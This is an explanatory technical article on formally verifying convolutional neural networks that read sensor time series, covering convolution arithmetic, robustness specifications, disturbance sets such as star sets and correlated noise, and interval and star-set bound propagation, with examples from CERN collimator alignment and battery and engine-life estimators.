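# Verifying convolutional neural networks on time-series data: methods and their limits

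## How a convolutional network reads a time series, and what verifying it means

The layers of a convolutional neural network (CNN) slide small sets of learned weights along their input. Engineers use CNNs on images and also on time series, which are ordered sequences of measurements with one or more values at each time step. For a time series, the network takes a stretch of signal and returns a class, an alarm or a number. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, worked with CNNs that estimate the charge left in a lithium-ion battery and the remaining useful life (RUL) of a turbofan engine, which is the operating time left before it fails. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, a CNN helps operators align the bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's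 beam. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) describe that network in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, in enough detail for it to serve as a running example here.

Verifying such a network means proving that its output stays acceptable for every signal in a stated set. Testing cannot prove this because it tries only finitely many signals, and adding a little sensor noise to even one recorded signal can produce infinitely many.

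### The window and the convolution

The network's input is a window of consecutive time steps, which can be pictured as a table with one row per channel and one column per time step. A channel is one measured quantity, usually from one sensor; some papers call it a "feature". The CERN table has 2 rows and 630 columns, with one row for a beam-loss monitor near the crystal and one for a monitor downstream at the absorber. The battery network that Pal and colleagues studied takes a table of 5 rows and 30 columns, and their engine network takes one of 17 rows and 30 columns. Some papers use rows for time steps and columns for channels, which changes only the notation.

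A 1D convolution preserves the order of the 1,260 numbers in the CERN table, which a layer that multiplied them all by one big weight matrix would ignore. Each output of the convolution also depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights apply at every position (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

The layer holds one or more kernels. A kernel consists of k weights for each input channel, plus a single number, the bias. To get the first output value, lay the kernel over the first k time steps, multiply each weight by the measurement under it, add up the products from all channels and add the bias. Then move the kernel one step along and do it again. Counting time steps from zero, output channel j at position t is

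y(j, t) = b(j) + Σ w(j, c, i) · x(c, t + i)

where the sum runs over all input channels c and all kernel positions i from 0 to k − 1. The documentation page PyTorch's *Conv1d*, for a widely used deep-learning library, defines the layer this way and notes that the operation is strictly a cross-correlation. A textbook convolution would flip the kernel first, but since training chooses the weights anyway, the difference has no consequence.

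Take a window with two channels and six time steps:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The example kernel has weights (−1, 0, 1) for channel A and (0, −1, 0) for channel B, with a bias of −1. At position 0, channel A contributes −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 and channel B contributes −1, so adding the bias gives an output of −1. The outputs at the next three positions are 1, 1 and −4. The output is high where A rises over two steps and B is low at the middle step.

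A handful of settings change how the kernel moves. Here is what each does to the same example:

| Setting | Meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Kernel moves one step at a time | −1, 1, 1, −4 |
| Stride 2 | Kernel moves two steps at a time | −1, 1 |
| Padding 1 | One zero added at each end of every channel | 2, −1, 1, 1, −4, −6 |
| Dilation 2 | Kernel weights sit two steps apart | 2, 0 |
| Causal | Zeros added on the left only, so no output uses a later measurement | 0, 2, −1, 1, 1, −4 |

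For an input of length L, kernel size k, stride s, dilation d and p zeros at each end, the output length is

L′ = ⌊(L + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

with the brackets meaning "round down". A window of 50 steps, a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2 give 24 output steps. With an odd kernel, stride 1, no dilation and p = (k − 1)/2, the length does not change.

Causal convolution suits a network that has to produce an estimate at every step while the signal is still arriving. Coelho, Hohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Temperature Modelling of Machine Tools by Neural Networks*, included temporal convolutional networks, which stack causal and dilated layers, in a comparison of architectures for predicting temperatures inside a machine tool. The dilation is there to extend the receptive field, the number of input steps that can influence one output value. For a plain stack of layers, Araujo,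 Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the formula

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

where k₁ and s₁ are the kernel size and stride of the first layer, and so on. A dilated layer counts as if its kernel had size d(k − 1) + 1. With kernels of size 3 and stride 1, each undilated layer adds only two steps, so it would take 315 layers to span the 630 steps of the CERN window. If the dilation doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4, …), nine layers are enough.

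The receptive field limits which outputs a disturbance in the input can affect. In the small example with plain settings, an error in the last reading of channel A can change only the last of the four outputs.

### From the convolution to an answer

Written out in full, a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many zeros and many repeated entries. For channel A in the example the matrix is

```
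-1  0  1  0  0  0
 0 -1  0  1  0  0
 0  0 -1  0  1  0
 0  0  0 -1  0  1
```

Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), treat a CNN as an ordinary layered network with the missing connections set to zero. This is convenient for verification because a convolution is then a linear map plus a constant, which turns a set with flat sides into another set with flat sides, with no loss of precision. Star sets, one way to represent such sets, rely on this property.

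Verification becomes difficult at the next operation, which after most convolutions is a ReLU. It replaces every negative value with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, it turns −1, 1, 1, −4 into 0, 1, 1, 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear map and could learn very little. But a ReLU has two cases, and both may occur across a set of inputs. The layer sizes that Fink and colleagues list imply 262,080 ReLU values per window: 630 steps times 256 channels after the first convolution, and 630 times 160 after the second. The parameter count doesn't reflect this number, because the network uses the same weights at all 630 positions.

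Pooling layers shorten the series by summarising groups of neighbouring values. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each group and average pooling keeps the mean, so on 0, 1, 1, 0 with groups of two they give 1, 1 and 0.5, 0.5. The output-length formula for convolutions applies here too, normally with no padding. Average pooling is linear and adds no extra work for a verifier, whereas max pooling adds cases to check, depending on which value is largest. The CERN network uses global average pooling, which takes the mean of each channel over the whole window and leaves 160 numbers. Its other components, batch normalisation and dropout, do not make verification harder, because after training batch normalisation is a fixed rescaling of each channel and dropout is inactive.

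The kind of property one can specify depends on what the last layer produces. A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The CERN network has three classes: "channeling" (the crystal is catching stray particles as it should), "no channeling", and "partial well", a weaker effect that operators do not want. A softmax function usually converts the scores into probabilities. It never changes their order, so a verifier can leave it out when the property concerns only the winning class. An alarm is often a classifier with a single output and a threshold. A regression network instead produces a quantity, such as a charge level in percent or a number of remaining operating cycles. It has no winning class to preserve, so whoever specifies the property has to decide how much error is tolerable.

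### What there is to prove

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and a required output property P. Verifying the network means proving that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X.

The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, uses this form and adds a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which included a time-series benchmark from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. The benchmark has 62 problems and three small CNNs that estimate the RUL of aircraft components from windows of 400 to 800 numbers. Some problems require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs shift by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

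Proving any of these properties does not prove that the estimate is correct. Bollig explains that it is hopeless to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network to classify them. The same is true of a formula that identifies good crystal alignment from beam-loss readings. Verifiers therefore check properties that people can write down, most commonly local robustness, which means that the output stays the same, or within a tolerance, for every allowed perturbation of one given signal.

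For a classifier f, a recorded window x and a noise limit δ, local robustness is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry of the table, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. If the network assigns x to class c, the statement holds when the score of c exceeds each of the other scores for every input in the set. With three classes, this means proving two inequalities.

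For a regression network with one output there is an output tolerance ε as well:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

The formula centres the permitted band on the network's own undisturbed output, so it measures only stability, and a network can satisfy it while being consistently wrong. In their experiments, Pal and colleagues instead centred the band on the actual charge or the actual RUL. A network can then fail with no noise at all because it is inaccurate, so a low score may be a poor measure of its sensitivity to noise.

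A local robustness proof covers only one recorded window and the inputs close to it. If 95 of 100 test windows are proved robust, the result is 95 separate proofs and a 95% success rate on the test set, but no proof for windows the sensors record later.

### Proof, attack and the three verdicts

A counterexample is an allowed input for which the property fails. For robustness, this is a disturbed signal within the limit that changes the class or pushes the estimate out of its band. An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each measurement to increase the error most. If the attack finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that signal. If it finds none, the property may hold, or the search may have been too weak.

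In the CERN study, Fink and colleagues ran the same type of attack with identical settings in two standard software packages, on the same 296 test windows and with the same permitted noise. The attack found no counterexample in 83.8% of the windows with one package (ART) and in 79.4% with the other (Foolbox), a difference of 13 windows. Foolbox therefore found counterexamples in at least 13 windows that had looked robust after the ART attack. Fink and colleagues call this kind of estimate optimistic. Neither figure is a guarantee, because nobody knows how many of the remaining windows a better attack would break.

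To prove a property, a verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the input set, rather than trying signals one by one. Finding the exact set of outputs usually takes too much computation, so most methods compute an over-approximation, which contains all the possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. If even this larger set satisfies the property, the property holds. If it does not, either the network violates the property or the over-approximation is too loose, and the verifier may be unable to determine which. Suppose a network's RUL estimate can vary between 118 and 123 cycles, the requirement is 115 to 125, and the computed range is 112 to 129. The network meets the requirement, but the proof fails because the computed range extends beyond it.

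Such slack builds up easily. Suppose two units in a layer both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow any difference from −1 to 1.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A method that relies on over-approximation alone is sound but incomplete. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks. Bollig shows that the whole network can be translated into formulas of linear arithmetic, with each ReLU becoming "either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z", and that an algorithm can always decide the resulting question. Deciding it can take very long, because the problem is NP-complete and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every additional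 ReLU. In the attack literature, "sound" has a different meaning. It describes a method whose reported counterexamples are all genuine, whether or not the method can prove properties.

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. "Unknown" covers both failed proofs and timeouts. VNN-COMP's scoring discourages guessing, since a correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, first runs an attack, then tries to prove the property from computed bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds.

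Of the two definite verdicts, "violated" is easier to check because it comes with a signal that the organisers can feed to the network. A "proved" verdict normally rests on trust in the method and its code, which is not always warranted. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples the input set, looks for the most extreme outputs and can report a property as proved if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound. However good the sampling, such a result shows only that an attack failed to find a violation.

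Even a sound method usually has a caveat about rounding. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, and close to a boundary the results can differ. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations when checking counterexamples, so, as Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, account for rounding in the proof, at least when running on an ordinary processor.

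### Where signals differ from images

Everything so far also applies to images, with small changes, but time series raise further problems for verification. Consecutive windows overlap, so one faulty measurement appears in many inputs, and the disturbances assumed for neighbouring windows must match where they overlap. Channels have different units and scales, so a noise limit that is negligible for one sensor may be too large for another unless the data have been normalised, and normalisation complicates the proof. The output is often a number, so the property needs a tolerance justified by the application. People also often act on a series of outputs, so a proof about one window may not cover the decision they make. CERN operators, for example, look for a peak in the channeling probability over a whole scan.

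## Describing a signal and its possible disturbances as a set of inputs

The definition of local robustness above gives every entry of the window the same noise limit δ and lets each entry vary independently. The resulting set of inputs is a box, defined for the CERN window by 1,260 intervals, one per entry. A box is easy to write down and most verifiers accept it, but real disturbances often have more structure. For example, a warming sensor drifts in one direction, and a fluctuation in the beam reaches both CERN monitors at once.

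Star sets can describe boxes and many other shapes. A star set is a centre plus weighted directions, with linear constraints on the weights:

x′ = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

The centre c is usually the recorded window. Each direction v is a table of the same shape, and the matrix P and the vector q define the constraints on the weights α. Pal and colleagues give the example of a window with four channels and four time steps, in which only the second reading of the first channel is uncertain, by up to 2 either way. This set needs only one direction, a table with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and its weight ranges from −2 to 2. A box needs one such direction for every reading that can change. The number of weights, m, is the number of free variables, and it strongly affects how much computation a proof takes.

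### How the verifier stores the window

Verifiers have stored windows in four shapes. The shape affects how much memory the verifier needs and which layers it can process without conversion, but it does not change the set of inputs or whether the property holds.

The simplest shape is a flattened vector, with the rows of the table laid end to end. It works with any tool that accepts a list of inputs with a lower and an upper bound for each. Only the numbering of the entries preserves time order. In the flattened CERN window, entries 1 and 631 belong to the same instant, while the adjacent entries 630 and 631 come from opposite ends of the window. A tool without a convolution layer must also expand each convolution into its full matrix. The first CERN layer has 161,280 outputs and 1,260 inputs, so its matrix has 203 million entries, mostly zeros unless the kernel is very long. Ladner and colleagues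 report that for the 2026 competition, the team behind nnenum, a verifier based on star sets, reworked how the tool handles sparse layers such as convolutions to save memory.

Tools built for images can also describe these inputs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced a star set whose centre and directions are images, with a height, a width and colour channels. A sensor window can be treated as an image one pixel high and 630 pixels wide, with the two monitors as colour channels. A 2D kernel one pixel high then slides only along time and computes exactly the 1D convolution. Laying the monitors out as two rows of pixels is riskier, because the kernel must then span both rows. A shorter kernel would also slide from one monitor to the other, and its output would depend on their order.

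Pal and colleagues instead kept the window as a sequence of channels by time steps. They extended NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, with a 1D convolution that acts directly on star sets. The layer convolves the centre and each direction separately, adds the bias only to the centre and leaves the constraints unchanged. The tool has to implement padding, stride and dilation, but it no longer needs a fixed window length. If the padding keeps each layer's output as long as its input, the same network can process 30 steps or 300. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) uses the same channels-by-time star for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

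Video needs a fourth shape, a block with height, width, channels and frames, because every time step is itself an image. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) treat all these shapes as one template in which only the number of axes differs. They tested the block version on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. At each of three noise levels, the tool proved robustness for seven videos, in under 40 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. More or larger frames add directions, so the amount of computation rises quickly. A two-channel sensor log does not need the extra axes.

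A native convolution avoids the giant matrix, but a large set still takes a lot of memory. With one direction per reading, the star set after the first CERN layer has 1,260 directions of 161,280 numbers each, which is again 203 million numbers. Saving that memory requires reducing the number of free variables.

### Which readings can change

Pal and colleagues sort sensor noise into four patterns, according to whether it affects one channel or all of them, and one time step or all of them. Writing C for the number of channels and T for the number of time steps:

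| Noise on | Disturbed readings | Free variables | Battery, 5 × 30 | Engine, 17 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, one step | x′(c₀, t₀) = x(c₀, t₀) + α | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One channel, all steps | x′(c₀, t) = x(c₀, t) + α(t) for every t | T | 30 | 30 |
| All channels, one step | x′(c, t₀) = x(c, t₀) + α(c) for every c | C | 5 | 17 |
| All channels, all steps | x′(c, t) = x(c, t) + α(c, t) for every c and t | C·T | 150 | 510 |

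Each α has a lower and an upper limit, and all other readings keep their recorded values. The first row could describe a single glitch and the second a noisy sensor. Pal and colleagues disturbed the last time step in their single-reading tests, so a proof from those tests does not cover a glitch ten steps earlier.

With equal limits, the set for noise on all channels at all steps contains the sets for the other three patterns, so a proof for it covers them too. Proofs for the smaller sets do not cover the largest one. Suppose noise on each of the five battery channels can shift the charge estimate by 1 percentage point and the tolerance is 2 points. A verifier can prove the network robust to noise on each channel separately, but noise on all five together could shift the estimate by 5 points.

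The larger sets take longer to verify. At the lowest noise level on the battery network, the average runtime rose from 0.7 seconds with one free variable to 36 seconds with 150. For the engine network, Pal and colleagues left out the pattern with 510 variables. They said that the computation was too heavy and that noise on every channel over a long period is unlikely in an industrial setting. The second reason is doubtful, because electronic noise affects every reading of every sensor all the time, and Fink and colleagues include this kind of noise in their CERN model. However, all 510 errors are unlikely to be near their limits in the one combination that does the most harm.

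### How far each reading can move

The channels of the battery network include voltage, current and temperature. An error of 0.5 is small for a temperature in degrees. For the voltage of a lithium-ion cell, which usually works between about 3 and 4.2 volts, it is over 40% of the range. With one radius for all channels, a verifier therefore ends up testing an absurdly bad voltmeter or an implausibly good thermometer. The remedy is a separate limit r(c) for each channel:

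x′(c, t) = x(c, t) + r(c)·α(c, t), with −1 ≤ α(c, t) ≤ 1

Pal and colleagues set the noise limits for the battery data at 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the mean. This works for a quantity like voltage, which stays well away from zero. It works badly for a current that changes sign as a battery charges and discharges, because the mean can be close to zero, which leaves almost no permitted noise. The same problem arises with the engine data, which are normalised before they enter the network so that each channel has a mean of 0 over the training set. A percentage of the mean therefore makes sense only for the raw readings.

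In their experiments, Fink and colleagues scaled the noise to each channel's standard deviation within the window. This avoids the problem of a mean near zero, but a window in which the signal varies little gets a small noise limit, even though the electronics produce just as much noise. A limit in the sensor's own units, taken from its data sheet or from recordings of a constant quantity, avoids both problems and can be converted afterwards into the units the network uses.

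### Disturbances that move together

Per-channel limits still leave every reading free to move independently. The CERN noise has two sources, and Fink and colleagues give each its own term:

x′(c, t) = x(c, t) + ε_com(c)·u(t) + ε_ind(c)·w(c, t)

The variables u and w lie between −1 and 1. u(t) represents beam fluctuations, which are common to both monitors, and w(c, t) represents readout noise, which is separate for each monitor. The budgets ε_com and ε_ind scale these two disturbances and were 0.10 and 0.02 standard deviations, respectively, in the main experiments.

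The smallest box that contains this set has a radius of 0.12. Inside the box, the two monitors' errors at one instant can differ by up to 0.24, when one reads 0.12 too high and the other 0.12 too low, but in the structured set they can differ by at most 0.04. At each time step, the structured set fills about 31% of the box's area. When Fink and colleagues replaced the structured set with a box of a single radius, the share of windows in which their attack found no counterexample fell from 79.4% to 66.9%.

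This set is smaller than the box but has more variables. Each time step needs one shared variable and two separate ones, so the whole window has 1,890 instead of 1,260. A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle this set if a small linear layer in front of the network takes u and w as inputs and returns the disturbed window. Fink and colleagues built such a layer, but they used it for attacks rather than proofs.

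The number of variables falls when several readings share one error and have no separate errors of their own. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, used this for 3D CNNs, which slide their kernels over the height, width and frames of a video. Their constraints can limit an entry of the disturbance, set it equal to another entry, or fix it at zero. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes the same patch in many consecutive frames and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

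Their method merges all entries that share an error into one variable. In the first convolution, the coefficient of that variable is the sum of the weights on the merged entries. If a(j, r) is the coefficient of variable r for output j, and ε(r) is its limit, the exact range of the output is

z(j) ± Σ ε(r)·|a(j, r)|

where z(j) is the undisturbed value. The order of operations makes the difference. Merging adds the weights first and takes the absolute value afterwards, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

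How far an output can move depends on whether the errors in the readings are independent. In the small example from the previous section, the kernel has weights (−1, 0, 1) on channel A and (0, −1, 0) on channel B. If every reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 independently, each output can move by up to 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. If instead each sensor has a constant offset of up to 0.5, the weights −1 and 1 on channel A cancel the offset, so only channel B contributes and each output moves by at most 0.5.

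| Undisturbed output | −1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range with independent errors | −2.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −5.5 to −2.5 |
| Range with constant offsets | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −4.5 to −3.5 |

With independent errors, three of the four ReLUs that follow are unstable, meaning their input can be either negative or positive. None are unstable with constant offsets, so the ReLU layer is as easy to handle as a linear one for this set. A constant offset also describes a badly calibrated sensor more realistically.

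Gains in real networks are smaller. On a video model with ten frames, Varghese and colleagues found that the ranges after the first convolution were about 1.2 times narrower than with ordinary interval bounds. The ratio stayed between 1.16 and 1.23 in later layers because, after the first ReLU, their method bounds each unit separately and no longer accounts for shared errors. They report up to 1.7 times higher certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. For a steering model with 30 small frames per input and a noise limit of 0.001, certified accuracy under patch disturbances was 84.2%, compared with 5.6% for CROWN-IBP, an established bounding method.

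A disturbance confined to a patch affects fewer values than an unconfined one with the same noise limit, so part of the gain in these comparisons can come from proving a weaker property. With equal limits, independent disturbances are at least as powerful an attack as correlated ones, because the box of independent disturbances already contains every correlated one, although Varghese and colleagues describe correlated disturbances as strictly more powerful. Their method looks fastest against an earlier star-set method for video when they use a variant that samples points instead of bounding them, but they acknowledge that this variant's results are estimates rather than proofs.

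Filters take the reduction to its limit, with a single free variable. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2025), Brückner and Lomuscio verify image classifiers against blurring, sharpening and camera shake. They let a filter change gradually from one that leaves the image alone to one that applies the full effect, as a strength z goes from 0 to 1. For a three-step moving average on a time series, the corresponding filter would be

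K(z) = (z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3)

The filter turns the middle of the three readings 1, 3, 2 into 3 − z. Because the recorded signal is fixed, every filtered reading is a constant plus z times another constant. A linear layer in front of the network can compute all the filtered readings from z, so the verifier has only one input to handle, however long the window is.

Brückner and Lomuscio compared this one-variable description with an earlier method that finds the lowest and highest value each pixel could take under any filter of a given size with weights between 0 and 1, and uses the box formed by these ranges as the input set. The box method proved nothing on any of the four benchmarks, even with the smallest filter, though a proof from it would have been stronger because it would have covered many more filters. With the one-variable description and a filter of three by three pixels, the verifier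 proved a network of 11.7 million parameters robust on 46 of 50 images for blur up to strength 0.2, and on 32 of 50 for blur up to full strength. It found real counterexamples for all the others. The experiments covered only images, but the algebra is the same for a signal, where a filter of this kind could represent a sensor that responds too slowly.

### Drift, shifts, stretching and gaps

A star set can describe several common faults with one direction each, while a box describes them poorly. For linear drift, the disturbed signal is x(t) + a·t, and the direction is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an amplitude error, it is x(t) + a·x(t), and the direction is the signal itself. A box that contains a drift reaching 3 units by the last step must also contain signals that jump up and down by about 3 units near the end, which a drifting sensor does not produce.

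Errors in time are harder to describe with a box. If a signal that is 0 except for a spike of height 10 at step 3 arrives one step late, its shape is unchanged, but the readings at steps 3 and 4 both change by 10. Any box that contains the original and the late version also contains a signal with no spike and a signal with two. *LogoRA* (2024), a paper on classifying time series, raises the same problem with measuring the distance between signals reading by reading when shifts are common. A common alternative is dynamic time warping, which aligns two series in time before comparing them and so, according to *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification* (2026), can recognise similar shapes despite local shifts or changes of speed. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) derives statistical guarantees for anomaly detectors under this distance.

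Small shifts in time can be described with the same kinds of set. If a signal can arrive up to five whole steps early or late, there are eleven versions of it, and a verifier can check each one with its own noise box. A delay of a fraction of a step, with straight lines drawn between readings, again has one free variable. The reading at step t becomes x(t) + a·(x(t − 1) − x(t)), with a between 0 and 1. Stretching is harder to describe because the error grows along the signal. A signal that runs 2% slow lags by a fifth of a step at step 10 and by twelve steps at step 600. As the stretch increases, a late reading moves through several recorded values, so its path is not a single straight line. The range of stretches must then be divided into many short pieces, or all the stretched signals enclosed in a larger set.

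Missing readings add many cases, since three gaps can fall in a window of 30 steps in 4,060 ways. If the logger records missing readings as zeros, a box that covers all these cases must extend the range of every reading to include zero. If the logger skips them instead, every later reading shifts to an earlier step.

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied several of these disturbances in a fault detector for reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. They chose random noise, linear drift, missing data and amplitude scaling after talking to domain experts. Scaling the amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, while removing up to half of the readings made little difference for most classes.

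Longuet and colleagues verified small, non-convolutional networks that read histograms, which a separate program computes from the signal. No available tool could calculate every histogram that a disturbed signal might produce, so they disturbed each signal ten times, computed the ten histograms and put a box around them. Using a hundred copies instead of ten widened the box by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as much computation. They point out that the box can miss some possible histograms and include some impossible ones. The verifier's proofs therefore hold for every histogram in the box, but not necessarily for every disturbed signal.

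### Whether the set matches the sensor

A certificate for an assumed set of disturbances can be useful in deployment even if nobody can say exactly how a sensor will misbehave. Its value depends on how the set differs from the disturbances that occur in service. If the set contains all of them, the proof covers them all. Impossible signals in the set don't weaken the proof, but they make it harder to find and can produce counterexamples that no sensor could deliver. The proof doesn't cover any disturbance that the set omits, however realistic the rest of the set is.

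A smaller, correlated set therefore makes the proof easier, but it relies on an assumption that needs evidence. In the CERN model, an error in one monitor alone cannot exceed 0.04 standard deviations, because any larger error has to appear in both. This is reasonable for beam fluctuations but wrong for a monitor with a loose cable. Fink and colleagues chose their budgets after studying the noise in normal recordings, which contain few such faults. Engineers can test such an assumption by recording a known, steady quantity, subtracting it, and checking whether the remaining error lies in the set. For a star set, this check is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

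Even a box of the right shape can be too small to contain the noise. Fink and colleagues treat readout noise as Gaussian, which is unbounded, and propose a limit at some multiple of its standard deviation. A single reading stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, but a full CERN window has 1,260 readings. If their errors are independent, all of them stay within that limit in only about 3% of windows, and a proof for that box would not apply to the other 97%. With a limit of five standard deviations, the box contains the noise in more than 99.9% of windows, but the verifier has to prove the property for a radius two-thirds larger.

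## Computing output bounds through convolutional layers

Once the input set is defined, a verifier has to work out what the network can output for the signals in it. Verifiers usually pass the whole set through the network one layer at a time. The set of values a layer can produce is its reachable set, which becomes the input set of the next layer. After the last layer, the verifier checks the reachable set against the required property.

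The main ways to compute output bounds for convolutional networks are intervals, linear bounds and star sets. They differ in how much they record about how values in a layer depend on one another. Recording more gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

A window of four readings is enough to compare them. The series is 1, 2, 4, 3, and the kernel subtracts each reading from the one after it, so its weights are (−1, 1) and its bias is 0. Only the second reading is uncertain, by an amount a. The convolution then has three outputs:

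1 + a, 2 − a and −1

A ReLU follows, and the last layer adds the three results. The network's output is therefore the total of the rises in the window, ignoring the falls.

### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper limit for every value. In a convolution, it is easiest to think of each range as a midpoint and a radius. The midpoints go through the layer like an ordinary signal, bias included. The radii go through with the signs of the weights removed and no bias, so if r(c, t) is the radius of a reading, the radius of an output is

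Σ |w(j, c, i)| · r(c, t + i)

A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

Suppose a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The first output, 1 + a, lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The second, 2 − a, lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The third is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Adding these limits gives a range of 2 to 4 for the sum, but the true sum is always 3 because a cancels.

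Each of the three ranges is correct on its own, but adding them as if they were unrelated introduces an error, because a sum of 2 would need a to be −0.5 in the first output and 0.5 in the second. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution nearly always share readings. With a kernel of length k and a stride of 1, a reading in the middle of the window enters k outputs of every output channel. Interval bounds do not account for this sharing, so they usually get looser with every layer.

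Computing bounds with intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice, no matter how many readings are uncertain, so many verifiers use intervals for a quick first attempt or for rough bounds inside a slower method.

### Star sets through a convolution

A star set, again written as c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q, does record the sharing. In the example, the centre c is (1, 2, 4, 3), the only direction v is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the constraints keep α between −0.5 and 0.5.

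Write W∗x for the convolution of x without its bias b. Because W∗x is linear in x,

W∗(c + Σ αᵢvᵢ) + b = (W∗c + b) + Σ αᵢ(W∗vᵢ)

The right-hand side is another star, with the same constraints on the weights. It contains exactly the outputs of the signals in the old star, since every choice of weights gives one signal in the old star and its output in the new one.

The bias belongs only in the centre because the layer adds it once to every signal. If it were also added to the directions, its contribution would vary with the disturbance. Pal and colleagues' formula for the 1D case omits the bias from the new centre, although their definition of the layer includes it. Used as printed, the formula would shift every output by the bias. VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt laboratory that develops NNV, provides sample code in its documentation, *Adding New Set Types*, that correctly adds the bias only to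 the centre.

In the example, the convolution turns the centre into (1, 2, −1) and the direction into (1, −1, 0). With |α| up to 0.5, every ReLU is stable, so the first two values pass through unchanged and the verifier sets the third entry to zero in both the centre and the direction. The final sum has centre 3 and direction 1 − 1 = 0, so the star contains only the value 3. The shared reading cancels because both outputs depend on the same α.

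Fully connected layers, average pooling and batch normalisation are also linear maps plus constants, so they map a star exactly to another star. In the networks described so far, only ReLU and max pooling can make the result inexact.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Now let a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The second output lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so its ReLU still changes nothing. The first lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so its ReLU is unstable. Plotted against a, this ReLU's output is a bent line that stays at zero until a = −1 and then rises. A single star cannot represent the bent line exactly, because a star contains the straight line between any two of its points. The verifier can either split the star at the bend, which is exact but may double the number of stars at every unstable unit, or enclose the bent line in a larger shape.

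The tightest such shape is a triangle. For a unit whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the verifier introduces a new variable β for the unit's output and requires

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two conditions come from the two pieces of the ReLU, and the third from the straight line joining its two ends. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* gives the relaxation in this form and notes that each unstable unit adds one variable to the star.

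Here l is −0.5 and u is 2.5, so the upper edge is β ≤ (5/6)(a + 1.5). The network's output is β + 2 − a. Substituting the upper edge gives 3.25 − a/6, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at a = −1.5. Since β ≥ 1 + a, the output is at least 3. The computed range is therefore 3 to 3.5.

The star set's range of 3 to 3.5 is exact. The output is 3 when a is at least −1 and rises to 3.5 as a falls below −1. Interval bounds give a range of 0.5 to 6, so only the star set could prove a requirement that the output stay below 4.

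The triangle contains points that the ReLU cannot produce. At a = 0 it allows β to be 1.25, although the ReLU would return 1, so it allows an output of 3.25 instead of 3. The output bounds in this example are still exact, because with one free variable and one unstable unit the extreme values occur at points on the ReLU's graph. The impossible points matter more when later layers use the loose value.

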